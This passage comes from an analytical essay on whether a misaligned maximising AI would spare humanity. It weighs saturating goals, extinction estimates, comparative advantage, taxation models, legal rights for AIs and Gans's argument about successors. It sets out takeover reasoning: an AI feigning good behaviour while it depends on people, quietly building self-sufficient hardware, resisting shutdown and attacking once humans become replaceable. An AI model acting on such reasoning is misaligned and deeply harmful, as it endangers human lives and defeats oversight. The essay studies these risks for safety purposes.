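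But this agent can still lose everything if humans switch it off. A one-in-a-billion chance of being switched off lowers its expected score by a billionth, which is 10²² times as much as it would lose by giving up a billionth of its stars. For a linear agent, the two losses are equal. An agent with a saturating goal would therefore be generous to humans if it considered them harmless, but might kill them if it thought they posed even a very slight danger.

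Let *k* be the chance that attacking humans ends in total defeat for the agent, and *s* the chance that sparing them does. If nobody offers a reward, a linear agent spares humans when *k* is greater than *s* + 10⁻⁹, while an agent with a saturating goal spares them when *k* is greater than *s*, give or take a negligible amount. The two agents choose differently only when *k* exceeds *s* by less than one in a billion. A saturating goal therefore makes little difference for an AI that could already take everything.

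Whether an AI's goal saturates matters far more if the AI might lose. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the likelihood of aggression depends on what the AI expects from cooperation compared with conflict, and that an AI less likely to win has less motive to fight. Suppose people can credibly offer an AI a thousand stars to stay peaceful, and it has a 1% chance of taking all 10²² by force. An agent that values stars linearly expects 10²⁰ stars from fighting, so it fights. An agent with a saturating goal, for which a thousand stars already scores 0.999 out of a possible 1, expects only about 0.01 from fighting, so it accepts the deal. If its chance of winning later rises to 99.99%, fighting is worth almost 0.9999, and it breaks the deal to gain less than a tenth of a percent.

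Yudkowsky doubts that such goals would be common or would last. MIRI's essay argues that a lazy agent might find that the laziest plan is to build a hard-working one, which then takes all the sunlight. Training might also give an AI a hundred wants, and a single one that never saturates would be enough to make it want a full Dyson shell. If one millionth of the agent's score in the example above is linear, losing a billionth of its stars lowers its score by 10⁻¹⁵. Even that is enough reason to take the Earth if the agent has no reason not to. Companies would also keep trying to build more ambitious systems. Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

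He also claims that an easygoing chess program would be no simpler to build than one that fights for every pawn. One reader offered a counterexample, HexHex, a program that learned the board game Hex by trying to maximise its chance of winning. Once it is sure to win, it makes no effort to win quickly. Its developers tried penalising slow wins, but this either had no effect or made it play worse. HexHex shows that simple training can produce a goal that saturates, though its opponents still lose after a longer game.

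### Motives to kill and motives to spare

A real AI might have many goals, some linear and some not. In his notes, Greenblatt guesses that if AIs with such mixed and unintended goals took over, about half of everyone alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He separates three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
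| A wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Seizing and keeping power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

If the three chances of extinction were independent, they would combine to about 22%, close to his rounded 25%. The figure for seizing power applies only if expansion hasn't already killed everyone.

Most of Greenblatt's optimism concerns the first cause. He argues that sparing people takes so few resources that a very small motive could be enough. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has such a motive, either because it cares slightly about people or because somebody gives it something in return for sparing them. He gives a 20% chance that the motive fails anyway, for instance because the AI is impatient, is racing others, or never acts on such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive is enough. He raises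 this a little for AIs that care a lot, and a little more for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

The 85% was the most disputed number. One reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any of Greenblatt's reasons, at no more than 10% to 15%. Another said that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly with being willing to spend a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but choose an extra galaxy over keeping the humans.

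Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that persists after you learn how much you have. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This fairly describes many humans, but it assumes a particular kind of motive, and Ord's figures show how much depends on that motive. The reader who gave 10% to 15% imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. It would give up the solar system to save them, but it wouldn't wait even half an hour, because more than eight million stars would pass out of reach in that time.

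Greenblatt attributes roughly 60% of his hope that AIs would spare humans to trade and 40% to kindness. He agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't care at all about keeping humans alive. The paperclip maximiser is such an AI, so only trade could motivate it to spare them. He later gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping people alive. He put the chance that trade would make this worthwhile at 75%, provided that the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to 35%.

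Small motives could also lead an AI to harm humans. An AI that acted on its slightest preferences might want to make the Earth beautiful, or fill it with intelligent life, in a way that killed everyone there. A reader of the sunlight essay asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also take a trillionth part of pleasure in exercising power over others, and thought death might be preferable to living under such an AI.

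Even if sheltering humans took few resources, an AI might still have reason to fear them. Some readers argued that an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. They said that once it had enough robots, it could make the rest of its plan much more predictable by releasing an engineered virus. Greenblatt answered that human coups usually kill a small share of the population, and that an AI gaining power gradually might only provoke a stronger response by killing people early. His critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI may not. The two sides disagree about *k* and *s*, and neither has good evidence about an AI.

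Greenblatt doubts that a very small motive would prevent many of these deaths. Compensating the AI for a five-year delay would take a little more than a billionth of its future resources. But if the AI thought that killing people would raise its chance of winning by one in a thousand, compensating it for sparing them would take a million times as much.

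## Whether living humans could be worth more than what replaces them

Humans might be worth keeping alive for the work they could do for the agent. A superintelligence would be better than they are at every job, but that alone wouldn't make them useless to it. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at making everything. People who expect AIs to keep humans around often rely on this result.

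### Trading with a worse worker

Mises Wiki's *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* quotes Ricardo's example of trade between England and Portugal. A certain amount of cloth takes a year's work from 100 men in England or 90 in Portugal, and a certain amount of wine takes 120 men in England or 80 in Portugal. The two countries need 390 men in total if each makes both goods for itself, but only 360 if England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine. They can then swap half the cloth for half the wine, which leaves England with 20 men to spare and Portugal with 10.

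A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a good if it can make that good by giving up less of another good than the other producer would. England gives up five-sixths of a lot of wine to make one lot of cloth, while Portugal gives up nine-eighths. England therefore has the comparative advantage in cloth, even though Portugal needs fewer men to make it.

The same arithmetic works for a far more productive AI. A paperclip maximiser might have machines that can work a total of 1,000 hours a day. In an hour, a machine can either make ten paperclips or repair one broken part, and 100 parts break every day. A person takes ten hours to repair a part and would take 50 hours to make a paperclip. The machines are therefore ten times faster at repairs and 500 times faster at making paperclips. But in the time a repair takes, a machine could have made ten paperclips, while a person could have made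 only a fifth of one. If the maximiser pays people the equivalent of four paperclips for each repair, it ends up with six more paperclips than if a machine had done the work.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives a similar example of an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers, but any computing power it used to steer repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. So it hires people to do the maintenance and pays them with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. The more valuable its own time becomes, the more it gains by handing over such work. On this argument, humans don't become worthless to the AI just because it gets cleverer.

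### The price of hay

The people in the example also need food and somewhere to live. Suppose the land and energy that keep them alive could run extra machines for a total of 120 hours a day. The agent then has four plans.

| Plan | Paperclips a day |
|---|---|
| Ignore the humans and do its own repairs | 9,000 |
| Pay the humans to do the repairs | 9,600 |
| Force the humans to do the repairs for nothing | 10,000 |
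| Take their land and energy, and run more machines | 10,200 |

Ricardo's law shows only that the agent does better by trading with humans than by ignoring them. The agent makes still more paperclips by replacing them, even if they offer to work without pay, so the humans die.

Let *L* be the machine-hours that human labour saves, *P* the machine-hours the agent uses to pay for it, and *U* the machine-hours it could run on the humans' land and energy. Trade beats replacement only if

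*L* − *P* > *U*

In the example, *L* is 100 and *P* is 40, so humans survive by trading only if *U* is less than 60. Their upkeep and their output would both be minute shares of what a galaxy-spanning agent owns, so the small share spent on upkeep doesn't help them.

Yudkowsky illustrates this objection with horses. Comparative advantage didn't save them from slaughter when cars arrived, because a horse's work may be worth less than the hay it eats. According to a reader of the 2024 LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. The population has since recovered to over 6 million, which the reader attributed to people enjoying riding. A paperclip maximiser doesn't enjoy anything, so it would have no such reason to keep a few humans.

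How large would *U* be for a real person? *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) describes humans as general-purpose machines that need remarkably few resources. They run on about 90 watts, repair themselves, and make more of themselves from dirt, water and sunlight. Donald Hobson replied in a comment that people have to eat plants, and that photosynthesis is about ten times less efficient than solar panels. If so, panels on the land that feeds one person could power a 900-watt machine. The person would have to be worth more to the agent than that machine, even counting the hours the person spends asleep. Some people might meet this standard today, while robots are still clumsy, but it is hard to believe they would against the best machines a superintelligence could design.

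Salib and Goldstein accept that trade fails if humans use whatever the AI is short of. An AI that is short of energy would seize the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". But people don't need advanced computer chips to live. If the AI has plenty of energy and too few chips, it can't run any more machines on the humans' share of the energy, so *U* is close to zero and the AI does better by trading. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might keep having enough energy, because it could end a shortage by inventing fusion reactors.

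This could protect people while chips are hard to make. But a chip shortage gives a maximiser a strong reason to build chip factories, and both the factories and the chips need land, materials and power. In the example, the agent switches from trade to replacement as soon as it has enough chips to get 60 extra machine-hours a day from the humans' resources. A maximiser can always use more machines, so after fixing every other shortage it will still be short of matter and energy, which humans also need.

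### What Ricardo took for granted

In Ricardo's model, each country can refuse to trade and live on what it makes, and neither can take the other's land. The LessWrong post on horses contrasts this with the model of Ricardo's evil double in a mirror universe, where the dictator of England conquers Portugal and sets everyone to work. The dictator still does best if each country makes what it is comparatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends on what he wants, and a country that doesn't trade dies.

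Ricardo also knew that his result depended on workers and money staying at home. In a passage that the Mises Institute quotes, he says that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if England's capital and labour moved to Portugal and made both goods there. He thought this rarely happened because people fear for property they can't watch over and dislike leaving their own country. An AI could move its machines onto human land without that reluctance. Although an English weaver could have moved to Portugal and used Portuguese methods, a human can't become as productive as the AI's machines by working beside them.

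Even if nobody seized anything, people might earn too little to live on. Commenters on the post pointed out that an AI can copy itself to do more jobs at once, and that supervising people takes effort. One asked what price you would accept to let a toddler make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's time is worth less than yours, but you might have to throw the dinner away. Another commenter objected that nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would do with its time, so it might gain a lot by handing work to people, even if they did it badly. That is possible, but the work would also have to keep paying a living wage to enough people.

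### An autocrat who taxes instead of robbing

Some economists think an AI that could seize everything might choose not to. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies theories about kings and bandits to an AI that doesn't care about human welfare. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson describes four situations.

**Humans can punish the AI.** The AI gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it, unless humans respond with fines or cuts to its electricity and computing power. They will do so only if the theft hurts them more than punishing it would. If a theft does humans 50 units of harm and punishing it would do them 30, the threat is credible and the AI buys its zinc. If punishing it would do them 80, the AI steals and humans put up with it. The threat also requires a government strong enough to hurt the AI.

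**The AI has rivals.** No government can punish it now, but people can move their zinc production to the territory of another AI that takes less. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have left, and *T* what it gets each year if it takes little enough that they stay. If it values next year's zinc at a fraction *δ* of this year's, it holds back when

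*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, it holds back if *δ* is at least two-thirds. The prediction assumes that people can leave, and that the rivals want them and don't collude.

**The AI has no rivals.** People can't leave, but they will make less zinc if the AI takes it all. The same formula applies, where *s* is now what the AI can take from people who have given up. A patient AI therefore taxes people and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson calls it a rational autocrat and expects it to be patient, because software that can be backed up has no natural lifespan. It might promise to limit its taxes so that people produce more. If it enslaved them instead, it would have a reason to feed, heal and educate them as long as that increased their output.

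**The AI has no long-term stake.** It gets one chance to rob people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. People respond by making only enough for themselves, so there is hardly anything to steal. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they haven't made yet. If that zinc will be worth 100 when it arrives and the AI could get 60 now by looking elsewhere, it pays in advance as long as it values later zinc at least 60% as much as zinc today. Otherwise it ignores them, and they still have very little. Thompson takes this argument from research on villagers and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. The argument depends on the assumption that robbing people who have almost nothing isn't worth the effort.

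Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three things at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it doesn't care about the future. But the model doesn't include the option of the AI removing the humans and mining the zinc itself. Thompson says in a footnote that the AI's attention might be better spent on interstellar engineering, which is the argument from comparative advantage again. Mining wouldn't need much of the AI's attention, though, because the AI could design a mining robot once and make copies.

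Suppose robots on the humans' land would produce *R* a year. After robbing everyone, the AI would then get *R* each year instead of *s*, so *R* replaces *s* in the formula. If *R* is 35, the AI taxes people only if *δ* is at least 0.92. If *R* is 40, the same as the tax, no *δ* below 1 is high enough, and the AI always does better to take everything and bring in the robots.

Patience can even make matters worse. If the robots take 200 units to build and bring in 50 a year, compared with 40 from taxes, the extra income covers the cost of building them after 20 years. An impatient AI might not build them, but one that plans for billions of years would. The fourth situation changes in a similar way, because people who refuse to make zinc still occupy land.

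Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, and they might pay it to limit harmful side effects such as pollution. This reasoning fits an AI with modest wants, but a paperclip maximiser that didn't need human labour would still want the ground people stand on, and it could take whatever they offered as payment. Thompson's results are best read as a good account of how a powerful AI would treat people it can't yet replace.

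### Secrets, variety and second opinions

Humans might also be worth keeping for what they know or how they think. Chakrabarti hopes that billions of varied lives will produce rare insights, and Miller and Turchin suggest that human minds might notice what an AI misses.

Knowledge seems the weakest of these reasons to keep humans alive. An engineer may know things about a chip factory that nobody has written down, and an AI that killed the engineer too early would lose that knowledge. But the AI could question or watch the engineer, or scan the engineer's brain. Knowledge would give it a reason to keep people alive only until it had finished learning from them.

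Variety is harder to copy from a single scan, because its value is supposed to lie in what people will think of next. But an agent could want variety without wanting people. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares tells a story about an engineer who is reassured because he expects an AI's values to be complex. The AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch them. Variety is useful to a paperclip maximiser only if it leads to better ways of making paperclips, and simulated minds could supply more of that variety than humans do.

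The argument from blind spots is the most interesting, because a mind can't easily check for mistakes it can't see. A simulated human could read the agent's plans and object to them just as a living one could, and much faster. But the agent would have written the simulation and might have built its own mistake into it, a fault living people wouldn't have.

Even a very small chance that humans would catch a mistake the agent misses could matter, because the stakes are so large. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent is making a mistake that will lose it 1% of everything, and that only living humans would notice. Keeping them is then worth one part in 100 million of everything, ten times the earlier figure of one part in a billion for sparing them. The argument still fails if the agent thinks there is, say, a one-in-ten-million chance that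 free humans would build a rival that took everything, because that expected loss is ten times the benefit of keeping them.

The agent also wouldn't need eight billion people to check its plans. A few thousand captives would give it most of the benefit with much less risk. It could also build machines with an entirely different architecture, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. Wanting a second opinion is therefore a reason to keep some minds unlike its own, but those minds wouldn't have to be human once others were available.

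### While the AI still needs people

Early on, an AI can't replace people. In a letter to the AI, Turchin warns that its computers would stop if nobody ran the power stations. Neyer, who worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, adds that any part of the AI's hardware might break, and that the AI relies on technicians to replace the part, factories to make the new one and world trade to deliver it. Neyer says it was very hard even to get a robot to plug an optical cable back in reliably. An AI that doesn't fully understand what keeps it running might kill itself by accident if it attacked the people around it, so it might treat them gently.

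Benson-Tilsen and Soares left out this danger because the agent in their toy universe never breaks down. Neyer's criticism of the model is fair, but the danger gives an AI a reason to spare humans only while it lasts. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Neyer had a good argument against suddenly killing everyone, but none against gradually automating their work. He added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people instead of treating them gently. Neyer answered that an AI would need a single world government to do that, since otherwise the countries it hadn't enslaved would attack its hardware.

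Hobson thought that an AI could quietly stop depending on humans. It might pose as a chief executive who works remotely, earn money by selling computer games, and pay for self-copying robots somewhere isolated. The robots could be ten times slower than people, as long as they were reliable. Once they could maintain the AI and build better robots, it would want every human dead.

The AI's reason to wait is very strong at first. By delaying an attack for a year, it loses about one five-billionth of the galaxies it could reach. If the year's preparation raises its chance of winning from 90% to 91%, it gains more than 50 million times as much as it loses. The AI should keep waiting as long as another year improves its chances by more than that loss plus the risk that people discover its plans or build a rival in the meantime. Once its robots can do everything, further preparation hardly helps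 but the risk from humans remains, so by the same calculation it should attack.

Good behaviour while the AI still needs people is therefore poor evidence of what it will do later. A plea that appeals to this dependence also stops being sound once the dependence ends, which is when people most need protection. Before then, a competent AI would see the point without the plea, though the plea could still help with an AI that is about to make the mistake of attacking too early.

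The delay would be useful if people used it to make the AI safe or keep it dependent on them. Neyer suggests watching for a sealed data centre that repairs itself and needs nothing from outside except discarded electronics. If anyone built one, humans would lose a major part of their protection. Hobson's AI would try to build one in secret.

Both sides can also gain by bargaining to avoid a war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects to get 40% of the resources by fighting, and prefers any peace that gives it more. If the AI instead has a 99% chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1%, it expects about 98% from fighting. It would still do better by accepting 98.5% and leaving humans the other 1.5%, which would be plenty for them. But nothing in the bargain stops the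 AI from reopening it next year, when it expects 99.99% from fighting.

### Contracts, courts and who enforces them

Salib and Goldstein want the law to make peace more profitable before an AI gets that far. Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, which can switch it off or change its goals. An AI with goals of its own will want to prevent this, and people will want to stop an AI that resists. Their model uses these invented payoffs:

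| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, much as companies can. An AI could then sell a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the sale. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won with a surprise attack, and neither has a reason to start a war. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which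 to sue. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either, because people would lose by honouring it, so the AI couldn't trust them to keep honouring it as it became more capable.

The rights would also make it possible to punish an AI for breaking the law by taking its savings. Without savings, an AI that expects its owner to delete it has nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people can still easily dominate AIs, to show that people mean to cooperate. This matters because even with trade, each side should attack if it expects the other to. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence, including a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today, although neither group could replace the other with machines.

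The arithmetic also depends on trade continuing for a very long time. If an impatient AI values each trade at 99.9% of the one before, the total never exceeds 3,000. Salib and Goldstein ignore impatience and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but at this rate no number of trades would reach 5,000. A perfectly patient AI faces the same limit on its expected total if the arrangement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing after each trade. For the expected total to exceed 5,000, that chance has to be below about one in 1,700.

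The model also ends when one side wins, whereas a victorious paperclip maximiser would go on using everything it had taken. If the humans' former land brought it 4 points in the time a trade would have brought 3, trading would never catch up with attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights do little good once human labour is no longer worth buying. They expect this to take longer than most people think, and they hope that brain implants or new skills will keep humans useful.

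The more basic objection is that courts work only while someone can enforce their decisions. An AI that could defeat every government would obey a judge only if it wanted to. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about AIs that could fight a war with almost no risk or loss. If the first AI that people consider for rights is already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." Their proposal is for moderately powerful AIs, which could do terrible damage but might lose.

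Rights could also help a moderate AI become an unbeatable one, since it could save its earnings and buy computers, weapons or political influence. In Salib and Goldstein's model, war is practically certain without the rights, and granting them makes it less likely or, at worst, delays it. But if the AI used the delay to become unbeatable, people would lose a war they might have won earlier. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would require them to report how they use their computing power. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely and any broad right to privacy. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped the AI become ungovernable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

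A paperclip maximiser would weigh such a penalty against what it could gain from the reachable universe. A court could take at most what the AI owns, perhaps a large part of the Earth's wealth. If breaking the rules raised the AI's chance of getting 10²² stars by even one in a billion, it would gain ten trillion stars on average. A fine could hardly deter it, but the threat of shutdown could, because an AI that is switched off gets no stars.

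Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Like a partly reliable off switch, this would make an early war worse for the AI. Both safeguards would stop working if the AI built its own chip factories and moved its computers out of reach. A maximiser that kept every contract in the meantime would still have good reason to spend its earnings on doing that.

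## Whether the optimiser's own use of resources can be turned against it

A paperclip maximiser's chip factories, processors, power stations and probes all contain metal that could have been paperclips. This suggests an argument from parity. The agent would kill humans because their atoms could be paperclips, but so could its own. If it tolerates so much unconverted matter in itself, it should tolerate the much smaller amount in people. If it won't tolerate any, it should turn itself into paperclips first, which would leave the humans alive.

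A participant in *Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers*, a LessWrong thread, made the related argument that a maximiser wouldn't get far without building copies of itself, and that it would have to count itself as a form of paperclip or it might "self destruct into paperclips". A goal broad enough to include useful machines might also include useful people. But replies in the thread pointed out that the agent doesn't have to value its copies. It only has to know that they help make paperclips, just as someone who sees no inherent virtue in growing cocoa still doesn't dismantle cocoa farms and try to build chocolate from their atoms. Once a copy becomes inefficient, the agent can take it apart. The participant mostly accepted this.

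### What a tonne of matter can add

Suppose a tonne of any matter makes a tonne of paperclips. The agent then leaves a tonne unconverted only while it expects that tonne to add more than one tonne of paperclips to the final total. This *marginal test* applies the sparing condition to each piece of matter separately, including the agent's own machinery.

For example, a 1,000-tonne factory might turn 50,000 tonnes of rock into paperclips before it wears out, while repairs by a human settlement of the same weight might add 600 tonnes.

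| 1,000 tonnes of matter | Paperclips it adds if left alone | Per tonne | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory with plenty of rock | 50,000 tonnes | 50 | Keeps it |
| A human settlement | 600 tonnes | 0.6 | Converts it |
| The last factory, with no rock left | None | 0 | Converts it |

If the agent followed the parity argument and converted its only factory first, it would make at most 1,000 tonnes of paperclips and leave the planet's rock unused. Converting the factory last yields 51,000 tonnes. The agent applies the same rule to itself and to humans, but the results differ because the paperclip yields differ.

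Passing the test might not save the settlement either. If its repairs added 1,500 tonnes of paperclips, the people would be worth more alive than as paperclips, but a second factory built from their matter would add 50,000 tonnes. The agent could also let them finish their work and then convert them into paperclips, but that would yield only 2,500 tonnes in total. The standard of one tonne per tonne applies only when matter has no better use than becoming paperclips, which is mostly near the end.

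The factories then start to fail the test as well. If the agent has three factories and only 40,000 tonnes of rock, one factory can process all the rock and the other two factories, so the agent scraps those two. Eventually the last factory has only itself left to process. It probably can't finish, because some machinery has to remain to bend the last piece of wire. *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 game by Frank Lantz in which the player is a paperclip-making AI, can end in much the same way. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki's page *Disassemble Memory*, the last project is to dismantle the AI's memory for trace amounts of wire, and the player then makes the last paperclips by hand.

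Another participant in the LessWrong thread asked whether the agent would ever get that far. In a universe that never ended, an agent that valued future paperclips as much as present ones could always get more by building better factories first, so it would never make any paperclips. Humans would gain nothing from this, because the agent would still want their matter for factories and starships. In the real universe, it can reach only a limited number of galaxies, so further investment would eventually stop increasing the number of paperclips it could make.

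How much of itself the agent dismantles depends on what it wants. If its goal was to produce paperclips rather than to have them, it would melt down old ones to make new ones, and would keep a factory for as long as it had energy. In Yudkowsky's fuller definition, the score also counts how long each paperclip lasts. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of paperclips would last a million years without maintenance, but ten tonnes of maintenance robots could make the other 990 tonnes last two million. Keeping the robots would nearly double the score, so the agent would never convert all its machinery into paperclips. People could do the maintenance instead, but the agent would have this reason to keep them only if they did it better than robots that used the same resources.

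### Too much trouble to kill

A stronger version of the argument is that the agent won't give up two paperclips to make one, so it will leave matter alone if collecting it would use more resources than it would yield. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun imagines that some machines in a paperclip-making civilisation go rogue, much as cells become cancerous. The central controller destroys many of them, but it may leave some alone because destroying them would use more resources than tolerating them. Perhaps humans could survive for the same reason.

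Suppose 1,000 people are hiding on a remote island. Their bodies weigh 70 tonnes, and the machines needed to hunt them down could make 200 tonnes of paperclips elsewhere in the same time, so the agent leaves them alone. But the island might contain billions of tonnes of rock, and once the agent starts mining it, the mining will kill them without any hunting. They would die even sooner if the agent blocked the sunlight or its factories overheated the planet.

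The agent also gives up less by hunting as time passes. The machines could make 200 tonnes elsewhere only while there was rock elsewhere to process. Once that rock runs out, the agent loses almost nothing by sending them to the island, and it still gains 70 tonnes. A rogue machine might hide in the space between the planets, but people need air, food and a mild climate, so they can't easily stay out of the way of an agent that has a use for the Earth.

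Turchin thinks the effort that thinking takes works in humanity's favour, because a young AI could spare humans now and consider his forty arguments later. He spent a year working them out, so he estimates that an AI thinking 100 times as fast would need days. The AI might try to predict his message without reading it, but it would then have to model his mind, and he would welcome that because it would preserve at least one human digitally.

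However, an agent can't use the same computing power to weigh pleas and make paperclips. If it can't spare the time, it will carry out whichever plan already looks best, and Turchin can't assume that this plan keeps humans alive. Suppose killing everyone looks slightly better to the agent before it has read anything. Reading the message would use resources worth five paperclips, and there is a 1% chance that it describes a way of sparing humans that yields 300 more paperclips than killing them. The expected gain from reading is only three paperclips, so the agent doesn't read it. It would read a message that took half as much computation and had the same chance of success. A writer with one good argument might therefore do better to send only that one. A maximiser the size of a galaxy would need only a negligible share of its resources to read the message, so this consideration would hardly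 matter to either side.

### An AI that fears its successor

The economist Joshua Gans found a more serious way in which the agent's machinery could work against it, which is that the machines it needs to conquer the world might not share its goal of making paperclips. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts from the "jungle economy", a model introduced by Piccione and Rubinstein in 2007 in which agents get resources through power instead of trade. Each agent can take everything from anyone weaker without using any resources of its own. Humans range in strength from 0 to 1, so an AI that has a strength above 1 and always wants more resources ends up with everything.

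But an AI that has just started up has a strength of 0, so it has to invest in power. Let *f*(*s*) be the resources that people of strength *s* hold, and *c*(*y*) what the AI uses up to reach strength *y*. It chooses *y* to maximise

∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

which is everything it can take from weaker people minus the cost of the power to take it. A paperclip catastrophe follows if each further step in strength brings in more than it costs, or

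*f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) for every *s*

For example, suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly across all strengths. If *c*(*y*) is 40*y*², the last step still brings in resources at a rate of 100 and uses them at a rate of 80, so the AI takes everything and has 60 units left for paperclips. If *c*(*y*) is 80*y*², it stops at a strength of 0.625, and the strongest three-eighths of humanity keep what they have. The AI can use only what it has already taken for each step, so the first step must use no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine an AI starting by persuading people or trading with them.

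Gans then makes two assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI therefore can't conquer anyone until it has switched on a power AI, and this gives it a control problem. In Gans's definition, whoever switches on an AI has a control problem if the new AI has a different goal, wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker hold between them, and is stronger than its maker. All three are true of the power AI. It would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's, and use them to gather more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, whereas it can make at least some if it leaves the power AI switched off.

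In Gans's model, the paperclip AI can safely switch on AIs that only do research, because they have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. These research AIs won't build a power AI, for the same reason the paperclip AI won't. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would remain powerless and get its resources through voluntary trade, and that humans would be no worse off than if it didn't exist.

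Turchin gives AIs similar advice. He tells them that creating a flawed successor would be worse than being switched off, because humans would probably correct and restart a switched-off AI, but a flawed successor would never let anyone replace it. He therefore recommends that AIs improve gradually, by learning and buying hardware, and keep humans around to help.

In a plain-language version, Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), Gans writes that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control. This seems wrong for an AI with a linear goal. A comment on *AI and the paperclip problem*, a LessWrong post about the paper, points out that such an AI would gamble. Let *M* be what it can make by staying powerless, *A* what it would get from a loyal successor, and *p* the chance that the successor is loyal. If a disloyal successor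 would leave it with nothing, it builds one when

*pA* > *M*

Suppose a paperclip maximiser could get one star's worth of paperclips by trading peacefully, which is a very generous assumption, and that a loyal successor might bring it 10²² stars' worth. It would then build the successor if the chance of loyalty were better than one in 10²². An AI with the saturating goal from earlier, which scores *N*/(*N* + 1) for *N* stars, would build it only if the chance were better than even. Gans's argument for restraint is therefore much stronger for AIs with modest goals than for a paperclip maximiser.

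The comment also explains why the maximiser couldn't wait for somebody else to solve the problem. People who aren't sure they can build a safe AI can leave it to others who share most of their values. No other AI has the goal of making paperclips, so if this one doesn't build a superintelligence to make them, nobody will. Its gamble would be bad for humans even if it failed, because the superintelligence might fill the universe with something else, such as staples.

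### Successors that want paperclips too

Gans's argument also depends on how far the successor's goal differs from the paperclip AI's. He considers a successor whose goal is to gain power and hand the resources it acquires to the paperclip AI. It could never be sure that it had enough power, so it would keep gathering more, using resources that the paperclip AI could have used for paperclips. This conflict arises because the successor's goal is separate from making paperclips. If its goal were also to make paperclips, it would stop gathering power when more power no longer led to more paperclips. The two AIs would then share a goal, so there would be no control problem even if the successor were far stronger.

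It is unclear whether the AI could build such a successor. The comment about gambling suggests that copying the code for its goal would be much easier than turning human morality into code. Someone replied that the code for a goal may not be in a separate module that the AI could remove and reuse.

Peter Salib, who also co-wrote the proposal to give AIs contracts and property, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that copying might fail because the goals an AI learns in training may differ from what the training rewarded. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it then trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. Each would see the other as wasting metal. Salib describes a real AI that learned to open chests with keys in a world where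 keys were scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest.

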